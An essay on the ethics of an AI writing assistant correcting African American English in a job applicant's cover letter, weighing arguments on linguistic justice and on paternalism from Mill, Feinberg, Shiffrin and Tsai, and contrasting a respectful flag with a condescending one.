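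Even if Flores and Rosa are right that using standard English doesn't win speakers acceptance, it might still help them. An employer can mark an applicant down once for a name and again for grammar, and writing "their parents" would remove the second penalty. Flores and Rosa don't deny this, and they say plainly that they aren't telling anyone to avoid the standard. They object to the promise that learning it will overcome racism. In *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*, Rosa and Flores (2023) make the same objection to assimilationists and pluralists, who they think both treat language as the thing that needs fixing.

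### Baker-Bell and the demand of 2020

April Baker-Bell, an education researcher and former English teacher, goes further in her book *Linguistic Justice* (2020). Its chapter "What's Anti-Blackness Got to Do Wit It?" defines "Anti-Black Linguistic Racism" as the violence, dehumanisation and marginalisation that speakers of AAE, which she calls Black Language, experience in school and in everyday life. She includes obvious cases, such as teachers silencing pupils for using it, but also telling Black students to code-switch to avoid discrimination, because this puts the burden of other people's racism on them.

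A teacher in one of Baker-Bell's earlier studies asked whether it isn't a teacher's job to prepare students for a world that will judge them by their language, fairly or not. Delpit could have asked the same question. Baker-Bell treats it as an example of the problem, because she thinks this preparation also teaches children to despise their own speech, and then themselves. James Baldwin (1979) argued in *If Black English Isn’t a Language, Then Tell Me, What Is?* that people despise the Black child's experience rather than his language, and that nobody who despises a child can teach him.

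Baker-Bell's evidence includes an exercise at Leadership Academy, the school in her study. She asked Black students to read samples of AAE and of "White Mainstream English", her term for the standard, and to draw the people they imagined speaking. Most described the AAE speakers with words such as "bad", "ghetto" and "thugs", and the others as "good", "proper" and "respectful". She also cites a 2008 study by Kirkland and Jackson of Black boys in a mentoring program. The boys drew AAE speakers with "criminal characteristics" and the others in suits and ties. One boy said that to get a good job "I gotta learn to talk White".

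The drawings are upsetting, but they show only that the students held these stereotypes, not that correction caused them. Television could have. The drawings by the boys in the mentoring program are harder for Delpit's side to explain, because the boys had just had lessons in contrastive analysis, which is supposed to be the respectful method. Their drawings give no sign that the lessons made them think better of AAE. Not every student absorbs the shame, though. In a piece published by NCTE (2021), Baker-Bell recalls discussing code-switching with one of her classes and a student replying, "What I look like using standard English? It don't even sound right."

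In July 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, CCCC published the demands of a committee of six Black scholars chaired by Baker-Bell. CCCC's *This Ain't Another Statement! This is a DEMAND for Black Linguistic Justice!* (2020) calls on teachers to stop treating Standard English as the accepted norm, to stop teaching Black students to code-switch, and to teach them about linguistic racism. The committee also wants teachers to stop telling these students that they must learn the standard to succeed because "that's just the way it is in the real world". It asks whether using the standard would stop people from judging them by the colour of their skin. It wouldn't, but the committee doesn't consider that partial protection can still be worth having.

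This is closer than it looks to the 1974 statement, in which CCCC wanted teachers to warn job-bound students about what employers expect. Teachers can't teach students about linguistic racism without mentioning that employers practise it. An assistant could tell the applicant that some employers will hold "they parents" against them, without suggesting that the employers are right or that the applicant must change the phrase.

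The 2020 committee also objects to people who aren't native speakers of AAE using it for profit while its speakers face mockery. An assistant can leave the applicant's dialect alone without imitating it, and a company whose assistant started answering the applicant in AAE would have trouble answering that objection.

### Three claims that need separating

Writers on this side often make three claims without separating them: that dialects are linguistically equal, that correction harms people's sense of who they are, and that correction upholds an unjust ranking. A reader can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

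The claim that AAE is equal to standard English is empirical, and the evidence for it is very good if "equal" means that AAE has a full grammar and can express what its speakers want to express. But Delpit accepts this claim and still wants to teach the standard, and the claim doesn't settle whether the applicant should send the letter. Bruch and Marback notice that the 1974 resolution is about what teachers owe students, while the background statement is mostly about what linguists have found. Linguistic findings were an odd way to defend a right, because speakers' claim to AAE would be no weaker if linguists discovered that it expressed some tense clumsily.

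Whether correction harms identity is also an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the correction. Baker-Bell's evidence comes from children and teenagers at school, where a teacher may correct them for years in front of their friends. An adult who reads one note about a letter they wrote may suffer little or no harm. How much harm is worth accepting for a better chance at a job is a moral question, and people will answer it differently.

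The claim that correction upholds an unjust ranking of dialects is partly moral and partly causal. Delpit agrees that the ranking is unfair, but she could still doubt that correcting a letter does much to maintain it. The 1974 committee hoped employers would grow more tolerant if teachers stopped enforcing the standard. This is plausible, but one cover letter makes no difference either way. This part of the case against correction is stronger for an AI assistant than for a teacher, because an assistant that edits millions of letters might make a difference. If it converts them all, employers could go years without seeing "they parents" in a competent application, and the rare letter that contains it would look even worse than it does now.

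Some people hold a version of the third claim that doesn't depend on consequences. They think it is wrong to help enforce an unjust ranking, even if refusing changes nothing. They can openly say that data on hiring wouldn't change their view.

### The cover letter, and who pays

On this view, the assistant should cut the letter to 80 words and leave "I been" and "they parents" alone. This is harder when the assistant has to join sentences than when it only has to delete words. Suppose the letter continues, "They parents be asking for me by name." The assistant could write "they parents trust me and be asking for me by name", which keeps the dialect and the sense that parents ask for the applicant regularly. "Their parents trust me and ask for me by name" is one word shorter but changes the dialect. An assistant that can't write AAE reliably would do better to drop a sentence elsewhere.

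The obvious objection is that the applicant takes the risk of acting on this principle, while the people who recommend it do not. Young published his essay as an academic, in an academic journal. The applicant needs work, and an employer who throws the letter away won't change their mind about dialects by doing so.

Baker-Bell would reply that the employer causes this harm and that asking the applicant to change shifts the burden onto the wrong person. She's right about the blame, but the applicant still has rent to pay. Sledd and the 1974 committee both suggest a second reply, that giving in to prejudice helps it last, so each accommodation makes things harder for later applicants. But that asks one person to bear the harm for a benefit that will mostly go to others. Flores and Rosa admire the Chicana writer Gloria Anzaldúa, who chose to mix her languages knowing how people would hear her.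 An applicant who doesn't know that an employer might object to "they parents" hasn't made that choice, which is a good reason to follow the 1974 committee and tell them.

The best reply is that the applicant wrote the sentence, so an assistant that leaves it alone imposes nothing, and the applicant can still ask for Standard English. If the assistant changes the sentence, it has decided that pleasing a certain kind of employer matters more than sounding like the applicant, and it may have guessed wrong about the employer. If the job is at a youth centre where half the parents talk the way the applicant does, "they parents trust me" could be the most convincing line in the letter.

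## The case for changing nothing unless the user asks

Someone could dislike "they parents", expect it to keep the applicant from getting the job, and still think the assistant should leave it in, because the applicant asked only for a shorter letter. This position doesn't depend on a theory of dialect. It applies to a banker's clichés as much as to AAE, and it mostly avoids the question of whether "I been" is a dialect form or a slip, which nobody can reliably tell from the page alone. Defenders of the position draw on philosophical work on paternalism, which means overriding or replacing a person's judgement about their own affairs for their own good.

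### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines acting paternalistically toward someone as interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the interferer believes this will make them better off or otherwise serve their interests or values. Interference can lack consent without going against the person's wishes, because they may not know about it, like an applicant who gets back 80 tidy words and sends them without rereading them.

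The condition about motive is harder to apply to software. An assistant that learned to write "their parents" because human judges preferred it in training may hold no belief about the applicant's welfare. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, compares paternalism to cruelty, which we explain by the state of mind behind cruel acts even though people can be cruel by accident or through ignorance. The comparison helps a little, but it seems safer to look for the motive in the people who trained the assistant. If they rewarded Standard English because they thought users would be better off with it, they acted paternalistically. If they just liked how it looked, the silent rewrite is high-handed but not paternalistic, though it still replaces the applicant's wording.

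Most classic texts on paternalism are about the state, but in the broad sense the term also covers individuals and institutions, which would include a software company. Philosophers distinguish weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist would change "they parents" because the applicant wants the job and the phrase may get in the way. A strong paternalist would change it even for an applicant who would rather lose the job than sound like someone else, because the paternalist thinks that preference is foolish. Soft paternalists, who step in only when somebody may be choosing in ignorance or under pressure, would at most check that the applicant knows how employers might react. Paternalism is "impure" when it interferes with more people than it protects, as an assistant would if it standardised every letter to correct some people's slips and so also changed the letters of everyone who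 chose their wording deliberately.

### Mill on custom

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known statement of the anti-paternalist view. Its harm principle allows society to use power over an adult against their will only to stop them from harming someone else. Mill writes that the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for using it.

This doesn't quite apply to the cover letter. Mill is writing about compulsion through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion, and an assistant that swaps a pronoun doesn't compel the applicant, who can paste the old sentence back. Mill's chapter on individuality is more relevant, because it is about why adults should make up their own minds about customs, and writing "their parents" is a custom.

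Mill grants that customs are some evidence of what has worked for other people. But their experience may have been too narrow, or it may be sound in general but not suit this person. The belief that employers want "their parents" may come from people who have only applied for office jobs. It may also be true of most employers but not of a daycare owner who grew up two streets from the applicant. Mill adds that someone who follows a custom only because it is the custom gets no practice at choosing. That point is less helpful here, because it also counts against asking an AI to shorten the letter.

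Mill thought that well-meaning outsiders usually get things wrong. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg quotes Mill's remark that even "the most ordinary man or woman" knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This is still true of the applicant's feelings, but less obviously true of how employers read letters. A model trained on a lot of career advice may already have more information about that than most applicants do.

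Mill exempted children from his principle, and also peoples he called "barbarians", for whom he considered despotism legitimate as long as it improved them. Anyone who uses his argument on behalf of AAE speakers has to drop the exemption for "barbarians", but it shows that someone can believe in liberty for adults while counting only some people as adults. Begon gives a similar warning in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, that whoever sets the standard of competence may build in an existing mistrust of certain groups. A developer would be doing this if it had its assistant correct AAE more readily than other departures from Standard English because it assumed that AAE speakers probably don't know better.

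### Feinberg's fishing boat

Feinberg wanted a right that holds even when the person is the worse judge. He models each adult on a sovereign state, which has complete authority inside its borders. A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, just as fighter jets over the capital do, though the jets are more serious. If the applicant has the same authority over their wording, nobody can excuse changing "they" to "their" by saying it's only one word.

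Whether it falls inside depends on where the borders are, and Feinberg admits that they are obscure. His list of what a person controls includes the body, private space, property and critical decisions such as what career to enter and whom to marry. He says liberals who don't want to fight over seat belts could draw the borders tightly and protect only the critical decisions, which would probably leave a pronoun outside. But he also includes decisions about what personal information to disclose or conceal, which fits the letter surprisingly well. "They parents" may tell an employer something about where the applicant grew up. Some applicants would want to disclose that and others wouldn't, and an assistant that edits the phrase unasked makes the decision for them.

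Feinberg later took a harder line. In a 1986 passage that Begon quotes, he insisted that "there is no such thing as a 'trivial interference'" with personal sovereignty. That is hard to believe when the interference is an assistant removing a doubled space.

Feinberg's version has an advantage over Mill's as AI improves. Mill mostly defends self-direction as the best route to a good life, so his argument weakens whenever someone else can find a better route. Suppose an assistant could predict, from millions of past applications, that using "their parents" would raise the applicant's chance of an interview by five percentage points. Mill's point about the mistakes of outsiders would be much weaker, at least for an applicant who only wants the interview. Feinberg would still leave the decision to the applicant, because he thinks self-rule must include "a right to err".

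### Shiffrin and the harmless insult

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's 2000 account of paternalism explains what could be wrong with silently rewriting a user's words, even though doing so coerces nobody and may well help. As Begon reports it, A acts paternalistically when A substitutes A's judgement for B's, on the assumption that A's is better, and aims to affect "B's own interests or matters that legitimately lie within B's control". A need not use force, cause harm or even be trying to help B. In one of Shiffrin's examples, someone is asking a question at a conference when another participant interrupts to ask it for them, believing they can put it more eloquently. The interrupter may be right, and the questioner may even get a better answer, but Shiffrin still finds the interruption insulting because the question was the questioner's to ask.

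A silent rewrite is much the same act on paper, and ruder in one respect, since the questioner at least hears the interruption and can object. Begon also describes a case from the philosopher Daniel Groll, in which a doctor worries that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient wakes. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed. The stakes in a cover letter are much smaller, but the structure is similar. Suppose the applicant would happily have written "their parents" and gets the job because of it. The rewrite did no damage, but the assistant still made a decision that the applicant could have made in two seconds if asked.

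Admitting that somebody knows more than you doesn't give them the right to choose for you. LSE's *Identity Threat* describes a case in which Tina substitutes her judgement for Ursula's about where Ursula should study. Ursula may accept that Tina is better equipped to make the choice and still resent her for making it.

Begon notes that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about cases like the conference. Jonathan Quong's rival definition requires an attempt to improve someone's welfare, which the interrupter isn't making. Fox (2019), in *What's Special about the Insult of Paternalism?*, denies that paternalism carries any special insult. Fox sees it as one form of a more general lack of respect and thinks the care behind it tempers the insult. This seems right about friends and parents, but an assistant may have no such care for the applicant. People may also mind being corrected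 by software less than by a colleague, since most of us put up with autocorrect. Even if Quong and Fox are right about what paternalism is, the interrupter has still taken over something that belonged to someone else.

How bad this is depends partly on the method. Cholbi compares two ways of encouraging a friend's thrift, insisting on no birthday presents and disabling the pop-up adverts on the friend's computer, and thinks the second interferes more deeply with the friend's will. A flag is like insisting on no presents, because the applicant still decides what to do, while a silent rewrite is more like disabling the adverts.

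### Words and doses

Suppose a patient asks for 500 mg of a drug when the right dose is 50. A pharmacist who supplies 50 gives the patient what they wanted, which was to get better. Patients have the final say over what goes into their bodies, and Feinberg starts with the body when he draws his borders. But hardly anyone cares about a number of milligrams for its own sake, and the pharmacist knows more about the right dose.

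The way people word something is part of what they express, as well as a means of expressing it. In a job application letter, "They parents trust me" tells the employer that families trust the applicant and gives some sense of who the applicant is. An expert can say which version employers prefer, but not which sounds more like the applicant. The applicant signs the letter and has to attend the interview as its author. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, counts identity and education among the matters that plausibly fall within a competent adult's control, and a home dialect is closely tied to both.

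A cover letter is a hard case for this argument because it is a way to get an interview as well as a form of expression. Whether writing "they parents" for "their parents" helps or hurts the applicant's chances is a factual question, like whether a 50 mg dose will work. A poem or a text to a cousin has no correct wording in that sense, so the writer's claim to control the wording is strongest there. The claim is weaker when the writer would gladly accept any wording that got them hired, but an assistant that sees only the letter can't tell whether this applicant would.

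### Teachers and assistants

The arguments for correcting dialect grew up in classrooms, and an assistant differs from a teacher in ways that affect them.

| | Teacher | Assistant | Case for correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A school or college employs them to teach writing | The user sets a task | Weaker |
| Age of the writer | Often a child | Usually an adult | Weaker |
| Power to grade | Yes | No | Stronger for comments |
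| Knowledge of the audience | Usually good | General | Weaker |
| Length of relationship | Months | Sometimes one exchange | Stronger for comments |
| People affected | Perhaps a hundred a year | Millions | Mixed |

The philosophers care most about age. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg describes parents who tell their children what to eat and when to sleep because "daddy knows best", and says legal paternalism seems to apply the same reasoning to the state and its citizens. In the 1983 article he says that parents have a duty to keep as many of a child's central options open as possible until the child can choose among them. This is a good argument for Delpit's position, since a child who learns Standard English can later choose whether to use it. It doesn't apply to adults, because Feinberg objects to forcing them to keep options open that they would rather trade for something else,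 and a job applicant may be willing to give up some employers' approval to sound like themselves. However, some users are fourteen, and an assistant often doesn't know a user's age.

An assistant's comments are easier to take than a teacher's because an adult can ignore them without losing marks. But this doesn't make silent rewrites easier to accept, because they don't leave the writer's own words visible as a teacher's red-pen corrections do.

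A teacher usually knows who will read the work, because the reader is often the teacher or an examiner. Keating defends copyediting on similar grounds on the Blog of the APA, arguing that an editor can fairly recommend one form over another given a particular audience and the writer's aims, such as publishing somewhere with established norms. An assistant that has only the applicant's letter knows about employers in general but almost nothing about this one, whom the applicant may have met.

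A teacher can let "they parents" go in September because there will be another essay in October, but an assistant may see a letter only once, minutes before the user sends it, which is a reason to speak up without being asked. This reason is weaker for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, because it needs to raise the subject only once.

A popular assistant's reach is a reason against automatic changes, because it repeats the same preference everywhere. Teachers vary in how pedantic they are, so across a country their preferences partly cancel out. In 1859 Mill complained that education, commerce and better communications were making everyone alike, and he warned that people "speedily become unable to conceive diversity" once they stop seeing it. But the same reach means that a short, accurate remark about employers could help many people who never had a teacher like Delpit.

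### When the assistant is a writing tutor

A user can also set up an assistant as a writing tutor. Cholbi argues that consent negates paternalism, and someone who types "I'm trying to improve my writing, please correct me" has consented. Delpit's doctoral student came to class to learn formal language and wasn't taught it. He would have been furious with a tutor that left "they parents" uncorrected out of respect for his autonomy.

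It can be hard to tell what the user agreed to. Someone who wants help organising an argument hasn't obviously asked for an opinion on their dialect. A tutor can settle this by asking at the start what kind of English the user wants to practise and whether to point out forms from their home dialect. The user's consent covers only the tutoring, so if they ask an hour later for help shortening a message to a cousin, a correction would again be unrequested.

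If a school provides the AI tutor for its pupils, the case for correction is about as strong as it is for a teacher, because of the school's mandate and the pupils' age. Silent rewriting still makes no sense, since a pupil who never sees the change can't learn from it.

Shiffrin's account also counts against tutoring people who haven't asked for it. In another of her examples, someone refuses to help another person build shelves because they think the other person should learn carpentry and won't without a push. An assistant that answered the request for an 80-word letter with a lesson on being concise would treat the applicant in much the same way.

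### Eighty words and no comment

The assistant should therefore cut the cover letter to 80 words, keep "I been" and "they parents", and say nothing about grammar. It should treat an applicant who wrote "utilise" for "use" the same way. If the applicant then asks "Does this sound OK?", that is a request for an opinion, and the assistant should answer frankly, including how some employers may react.

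A strict reading of this view would leave the typo "parnets" uncorrected, which seems silly. Sheintul's example about gifts suggests how the view could allow the correction. Amy gives her co-worker Sam a book for his birthday, knowing that he likes reading, and she owes him no apology even though he never asked for it. If Sam had told her that he disliked reading and didn't want a book, and she gave him one anyway because she thought he was missing out, she would wrong him. Fixing "parnets" is like giving the welcome book, and the assistant can mention the fix in a few words. But Sheintul doubts that the giver's belief that a gift is welcome can settle the matter, because the belief may be false. Similarly, a model can be confident that most applicants want Standard English without having this applicant's consent.

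### The cost of saying nothing

Saying nothing is also a choice, and the applicant could lose the job because of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists withholding information a person has a right to among the clear cases of interference, and Cholbi agrees that an omission can be paternalistic. If a developer trained its assistant to avoid discussing dialect because users might find it upsetting, the developer would be managing users for their own good, like a doctor who hides a diagnosis. Feinberg himself thought that a person who was simply mistaken about a fact "would welcome being set right".

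Defenders of nudging, which means steering people's choices without removing any options, argue that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, and whatever it puts at eye level will sell better. This argument applies less well to the letter, because the applicant has already chosen an arrangement of the words and the assistant can leave it as it is.

That is a decent defence of not changing the letter, but not of keeping quiet about the problem. George Tsai, whose work Begon discusses, argues that even offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic if it pre-empts their own deliberation and comes from distrust of their ability to weigh things up. An applicant who has been hearing about "they parents" from teachers since the age of six may have decided long ago what to do about it, and won't enjoy hearing it again. But Quong points out that we can suppose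 someone blamelessly lacks a piece of information without thinking less of them, and an assistant that mentions that some employers expect "their parents" is supposing only that. Mill, too, was happy for people to reason with and try to persuade each other.

So the philosophers who argue best against changing the letter offer little support for saying nothing about it. The better argument for silence is practical. An assistant that comments whenever it might help will comment on nearly everything, even though the applicant only wanted 80 words.

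## The case for telling users something they did not ask about

Suppose you ask a colleague whether your cover letter fits on one page, and the colleague notices that you've addressed it to the wrong company. You would be annoyed to learn later that they had noticed and said nothing. People who want assistants to speak up unasked start from cases like this. They hold that someone who respects you tells you once what you would want to know and leaves the decision to you. Developers rely on a similar idea when their published specs compare an assistant to a friend or an employee.

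An assistant can point out a possible problem without correcting it. It cuts the letter to 80 words, leaves "I been" and "they parents" in it, and puts its flag in the chat, because a bracketed comment in the letter could easily reach the employer. Shiffrin's interrupter at the conference took over somebody else's question, but a flag is more like whispering to the questioner that the microphone is off. If the applicant ignores it, the letter goes out in their own words.

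The wrong company name in an application is an easy case because it is always a mistake. Some applicants write "they parents" on purpose, and it's less clear that they would want an assistant to mention it.

### Mill and the unsafe bridge

Mill objected to overruling adults, but not to advising them. In *On Liberty* he denies that his doctrine is one of "selfish indifference". Advice and encouragement may be offered to an adult, "even obtruded on him", so long as he makes the final decision. In a passage that closely fits the cover letter, Mill writes that warning someone beforehand that others will look down on him does him a service, because he would prefer to avoid it. Mill wished people did this more often and blamed politeness for stopping them.

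Mill was writing there about people whose folly or bad taste deserves a low opinion, and he goes on to hope that one person could honestly tell another "that he thinks him in fault". The applicant isn't at fault, but a warning about other people's opinions is useful whether or not they are fair, and an assistant can give it without joining in the criticism.

Mill's best-known example of a warning, later in *On Liberty*, is a man about to cross a bridge that people know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may grab him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because Mill takes liberty to mean doing what you want, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". When harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back, unless he is a child, delirious,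 or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version of this case to explain soft paternalism. In its version, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody nearby can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but only to find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes keep holding him. Feinberg's soft paternalism also lets people provide information or point out a flaw in someone's reasoning when that person isn't acting fully voluntarily. After that, they must respect whatever the person voluntarily chooses.

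The case for interfering with the letter is much weaker than the case for grabbing the man. The employer's reaction is only a risk, and an assistant that can return 80 words has time to add a sentence. Silently rewriting the letter is therefore like seizing someone who is close enough to hear a warning. Flagging the problem is the warning that Mill allows, and it hardly counts as paternalism of any kind, since it doesn't stop anyone from acting.

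The bridge analogy is imperfect because warning people about a rotten bridge doesn't make it more rotten, but employers' attitudes might harden if every warning leads another applicant to switch to Standard English. Flagging would still do less of this harm than automatic rewriting, because some applicants will keep their original wording despite the warning.

### What the applicant may not know

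The man at the bridge can't see the rot, but an applicant who speaks AAE and went through American schools has probably heard about "they parents" many times, so the warning tells them almost nothing new. Delpit claimed that people without power tend to notice it most. If she's right, the applicant may know more about how employers react to AAE than the engineers who trained the assistant.

Some applicants don't know how employers see a phrase like "they parents". This may be true of a fifteen-year-old writing a first job application, or of someone who learned English from AAE-speaking neighbours and can't yet tell which forms an office would expect. Others, who may well be more common, know what employers think of the phrase but don't notice that it's in their letter. People trying to write Standard English leave in forms from home because, as with typos, they read what they meant to write.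 They need someone to point out the phrase, but not to explain how employers see it.

Whether a flag is useful also depends on whether the user is mistaken about a fact or simply has different values. The encyclopedia contrasts a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he'll float gently down with one who jumps because he believes in being spontaneous. Similarly, a flag can help an applicant who thinks that no employer minds "they parents". It doesn't help one who already knows that some do and would rather work for the others, and an assistant that tried to persuade this applicant to change the phrase would be challenging their values, not correcting a mistake.

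Since the assistant can't tell these people apart, some of its flags will go to people who don't need them. Mill's discussion of poisons in *On Liberty* suggests that this is tolerable. He thought the law could require a warning label on a poisonous drug, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. A chemist buying arsenic doesn't need the label, but it does her no harm. People can, however, wish not to hear a remark about their language again. The label is also on every bottle, so the chemist doesn't read it as a comment on her competence. If an assistant flags "they parents" but not a banker's "utilise" and "going forward", it singles out some users, who may take the flag as a comment on them.

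### How giving reasons can insult someone

George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can sometimes "convey insult", although philosophers usually treat it as the respectful alternative to force and trickery.

Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, discusses Tsai's main example. Several law schools and philosophy PhD programs have just accepted Peter's daughter, Claire, and she has a month to choose between them. Peter doubts she can weigh the decision properly. That same evening he shows her income statistics and placement data, all of which could be accurate, along with testimonials about the climate for women and much else. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to hearing that he's wrong.

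Tsai holds that persuasion like Peter's is paternalistic when it meets three conditions. The persuader must act out of distrust of the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her well-being. He must convey that distrust to her, directly or indirectly. And he must intrude on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently, as she needs to if the decision is to be her own.

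Suppose the applicant is a woman who speaks African American English fluently and writes Standard English all day at her current job. She put "they parents" in the letter because she wants to work for people who won't mind it. The assistant cuts the letter to 80 words and mentions that some employers will expect "their parents".

Telling a user something she didn't ask about needn't involve distrust. Developers can train an assistant to mention a fact because some users lack it, without thinking that she's bad at weighing facts. Galley quotes Tsai's distinction between distrusting someone's judgement, her capacity to see what is good for her, and distrusting her will, her capacity to act on what she sees. Mentioning a fact once implies neither kind of distrust. It would be different if the developers assumed that people who write AAE generally haven't thought about how it comes across.

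The flag may still convey distrust. She has probably heard nearly the same sentence from people who did think she couldn't speak properly, and she can't see that the assistant has a kinder reason for saying it. If she also notices that the assistant never comments on her manager's "utilise", she'll conclude that it thinks she can't speak properly either.

Because the applicant made her decision yesterday, twenty words can reopen it but can't pre-empt it. Reopening it, perhaps just as she is about to press send, is a small intrusion on someone who only wanted a shorter letter. But Peter could have waited a few weeks to see whether Claire wanted his help, whereas an assistant that waits for the applicant to bring up grammar may never get the chance to mention it.

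So a single flag may convey distrust without being motivated by it, and it intrudes only slightly. It could still be disrespectful in some other way, since Tsai offers his conditions only as jointly sufficient for paternalism. But he seems to be arguing against more substantial interventions than one sentence. Repeated flags are much closer to what he objects to. By the third letter she plainly has the information, so a third flag makes sense only if the assistant, or whoever trained it, doubts her judgement or her will.

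Galley replies to Tsai that distrust, its expression and intrusion all come in degrees, and that Peter's case is convincing because of added details such as the large amount of evidence, his certainty and his closed mind. If Peter had merely thought that Claire might have missed an article or a statistic, telling her about it would be much closer to harmless. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, likewise argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. They seem to be right about Peter, whose manner would be irritating whatever evidence he brought. But a modest, open-minded Peter with a single article would still be irritating if he brought articles to Claire and never to her brother. For an assistant, that selectiveness is probably a bigger danger than being overbearing.

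Silence can express distrust too. In Galley's example, a professor called David is on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation when he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready for his lecture, but he decides that Rebecca is a lost cause and drops the subject. Galley thinks David treats her paternalistically by acting on the assumption that she can't engage with reasons. Galley is writing about moral and political persuasion, not possessive pronouns, but a developer would be making much the same assumption as David if its assistant warned most applicants about risky wording and kept quiet with AAE speakers because they might take it badly.

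This rules out only one reason for keeping quiet. Galley does not object if David keeps quiet because he would rather drink his coffee than argue. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't mention grammar because the user asked only for 80 words isn't distrusting anyone.

### When a flag is defensible

Mill's reasons for warning people and Tsai's worries about doing so can both be right, and together they suggest when it is worth telling users something they did not ask about.

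1. The user probably lacks the information. A warning is for people who don't know, and telling people what they already know suggests that you think they don't. Inconsistent forms within one letter make an oversight a little more likely, though they don't prove one.
2. Something real depends on it. A job does, and a text to a cousin doesn't. Nobody shouts a warning about a puddle.
3. The assistant knows roughly who will read the text. A cover letter goes to an employer, but a paragraph pasted in with no explanation might be dialogue from a novel. If the user has described the employer, that description should count for more than a generalisation about employers.
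4. The flag is short. One sentence leaves the user's deliberation almost untouched, while Peter's stack of evidence was enough to take over the whole evening.
5. The assistant doesn't repeat it after a refusal. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, locates the wrong of objectionable persuasion in its being contrary to the person's will. On that account, a second flag after "leave it" is wrong even if it would have got the applicant the job. An assistant with a memory should carry the refusal over to the next letter, and should treat "don't comment on my grammar" as a refusal in advance.
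6. The wording is about the reader's likely reaction and not the writer's error. The assistant knows something about how employers read letters. It can't tell from the page whether the writer made an error at all.

Some of these trade off against each other. When a lot is at stake, a fairly small chance that the user doesn't know may be enough, as with the label on the poison. How small depends partly on how many people will get a pointless remark for each one it helps, which matters more for an assistant with millions of users than for a colleague. But once the user has said no, higher stakes don't entitle the assistant to ask again.

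The misspelling "parnets" is clearly worth flagging, but "kids" isn't, because few employers will care about it. The most useful flag might be for stressed BIN. If the applicant wrote "I BIN working with kids", the assistant could mention that some readers won't know this means they have done it for a long time. This would give the applicant a chance to get credit for their experience, and it doesn't involve anyone's opinion of African American English.

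Mill also had doubts about advisers who profit from their advice. He was thinking of people such as gambling-house keepers, but a company that sells a writing tool also has an interest in finding things to fix. If its assistant flags more than users turn out to want, that interest may be part of the reason.

### A good flag and a bad one

Here is a good flag for the cover letter:

> Here's your letter at 80 words. I kept "I been" and "they parents" as you wrote them. Some employers expect "I have been" and "their parents" in an application, so I can write a version with those if you'd like.

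And here is a bad one:

> Here's your letter at 80 words. I didn't change your wording, but I noticed two grammar mistakes. "I been" should be "I have been", and "they parents" should be "their parents". Proper English shows employers that you're serious about the job, so I strongly recommend fixing these before you send it!

The bad flag isn't rude, and plenty of kind people would write something like it to a friend. Both versions leave the letter unchanged, pick out the same two phrases and suggest the same alternatives.

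In the bad flag, the assistant calls the phrases mistakes, which is unfair. It also gives an applicant who knows that "they parents" follows a grammatical rule a good reason to dismiss the whole note, including the useful part about employers. Everything the assistant asserts in the good flag is true whether the phrase was a slip, a habit or a choice.

"Serious about the job" is worse than "mistakes" because it turns a remark about two phrases into one about the applicant's character. It also implies that they haven't thought about how to present themselves, which is the distrust that Tsai describes. "Some employers expect" allows that the applicant may know better, since an applicant who has met this employer can judge whether the warning applies. Galley notes that Tsai himself recommended hedging and prefacing as ways to acknowledge that the decision belongs to the other person.

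The bad flag's confident tone is also a problem. Galley distinguishes persuading people, which requires them to see why the reasons support the conclusion, from getting them to defer. "Should be" states a rule, and an applicant who assumes the software is right will probably obey it. The good flag can still influence people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cass Sunstein, an early advocate of nudging, counts even warnings and reminders as nudges. But an applicant who does nothing about the good flag keeps the original wording, so any nudge has to overcome inertia rather than exploit it.

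The plainer flag works better than a third version that a nervous developer might prefer, which opens with two sentences about how AAE is a rich and valid dialect with its own grammar. Those sentences are true, but the assistant doesn't know whether the applicant speaks AAE. An applicant who does hardly needs to be told it's a real dialect, and one who simply mistyped would be baffled. With the plainer flag, an applicant who mistyped, or who meant to write Standard English and missed a line, will ask for the other version. An applicant who chose her words can answer "leave it", and the assistant should then leave it without asking whether she's sure.

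## Does correction help the person corrected?

The first two positions disagree partly about facts. Delpit and Fish assume that schools can teach people Standard English and that employers will treat them better for it. Baker-Bell thinks correction teaches children to despise the way they talk, and the 2020 committee doubts that the standard protects anyone from racism. Researchers have tested versions of these claims since the early 1970s, mostly on schoolchildren and college students. Few have studied anyone like the applicant, an adult who hasn't signed up for a lesson.

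### Teaching speakers of AAE

In 1973 Ann Piestrup published a study of more than two hundred first-graders in mostly Black classrooms in Oakland. John Rickford's *Using the Vernacular to Teach the Standard* describes how some of their teachers kept interrupting children who read aloud with AAE pronunciations. These teachers treated the pronunciations as reading errors and made the children repeat the words, often many times. Some of the children resorted to guessing, and others withdrew, "speaking softly, and as seldom as possible".

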